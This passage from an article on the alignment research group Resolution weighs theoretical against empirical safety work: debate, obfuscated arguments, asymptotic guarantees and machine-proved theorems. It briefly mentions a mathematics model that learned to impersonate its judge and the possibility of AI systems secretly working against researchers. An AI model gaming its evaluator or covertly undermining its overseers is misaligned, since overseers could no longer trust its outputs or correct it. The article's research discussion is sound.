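The Sparrow story is an anecdote about an old model, and Irving accepts that generalisation may improve as models do. The Go example is closer to the problem of training against a weak judge. It resembles the case of Kenton and colleagues' mathematics model, which learned to impersonate its judge. But Kenton and colleagues found that problem through experiments, and an experiment also showed that adding a critic helped. A supporter of empirical work could reasonably say that the companies will find later problems the same way.

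That reply assumes that a problem will become visible while there is still time to fix it. Irving's best counterexample is the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can locate. He says current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, so experiments with them may not reveal how such arguments would affect long debates between stronger systems. Theorists can study those debates on paper now, but Barnes and Christiano discovered the problem by watching people argue, and the theory came afterwards.

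Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, makes a more general case for proofs. UK AISI quotes her view on the fund's website that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Training can exploit weaknesses that testers missed, but a proof would rule those weaknesses out if its assumptions held. This is a strong reason to want a proof, though it doesn't make finding one any easier.

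### Do the theorems describe real networks?

The usual objection to theory is that its assumptions do not hold for neural networks. Resolution largely agrees. Among other things, it seeks asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely if training time, data or some other quantity is large enough. Researchers have proved such results for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks. It will instead make assumptions about the training process, prove what follows from them, and try to bring real training closer to them.

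Such a guarantee may also be of little use for a training run of realistic size. Suppose a theorem limits the chance of unsafe behaviour to 1,000/√n after n training examples. After a million examples the limit is 100%, which is no restriction. Reducing it to 0.1% takes a trillion examples. Prover-estimator debate has a similar difficulty, since its proof allows for far more computation than anyone would use.

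Irving's answer draws on physics, the field of his doctoral research. Engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without a theory of its atoms. Similarly, a theory of alignment might describe a model as a large collection of rules of thumb plus some explicit reasoning, and ignore the details of the network. This is plausible, but engineers trust beam theory because they have tested it by loading many beams. Alignment theorists would need predictions that experimenters can check on existing models, and even those checks would not cover the superintelligent systems that Irving most wants to understand.

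OpenAI funds outside research because today's methods may stop scaling, a reason that holds even if theory is unlikely to succeed. For example, if those methods have a 70% chance of being good enough and a theoretical approach has an independent 10% chance, having both raises the chance that at least one works to 73%. If theory would succeed only where current methods do, it adds nothing. A small grant can therefore be worthwhile, but only if it funds research that would not fail for the same reasons as the companies' own.

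Time is the other difficulty. Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two to three years, though he hopes it will take longer. If he is right, theory that progresses as slowly as debate has would come too late. That is the main reason Resolution intends to have AI systems do much of the work.

### Theorems proved by machines

Resolution's founders say that AI coding agents have become good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and that frontier models have more recently begun to produce mathematical research. Their main example of such research is the refutation of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a proof is either valid or not, and models learn best from tasks that a computer can mark.

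Proofs also give researchers a second way, besides experiments, to reject bad ideas. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. About 45 good ideas and 190 bad ones pass, so 19% of the remaining ideas are good. If a theoretical test with the same error rates follows, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 41 good ideas and 38 bad ones remain, so just over half are good.

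This fails if both tests miss the same flaw. Suppose 100 of the bad ideas rest on a definition of safety that leaves out something important, and they pass both tests because the experiment and the theorem use that definition. The share of good ideas then falls to about 23%. Checking the proof would not reveal the problem, because every step could be valid. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run.

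*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which the founders cite, raises the same worry about judgements that even experts find hard. The founders plan to have experienced people direct the models and to use models from different families to check one another. This cross-checking may catch fewer errors than they hope, since Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes.

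Automation will also speed up the empirical work that theory competes with. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used AI, under the researchers' supervision, to suggest ideas, carry out experiments and draft parts of the paper. Large companies can do this too, with more computing power and earlier access to the best models. Theory therefore gains on experiment only if automation speeds it up more. Resolution is betting that it will, but its founders are not confident that automated research will work in time, even if none of the AI systems involved is secretly working against them. They also expect their theories to stay simplified enough that experiments could always add something to a formal proof.
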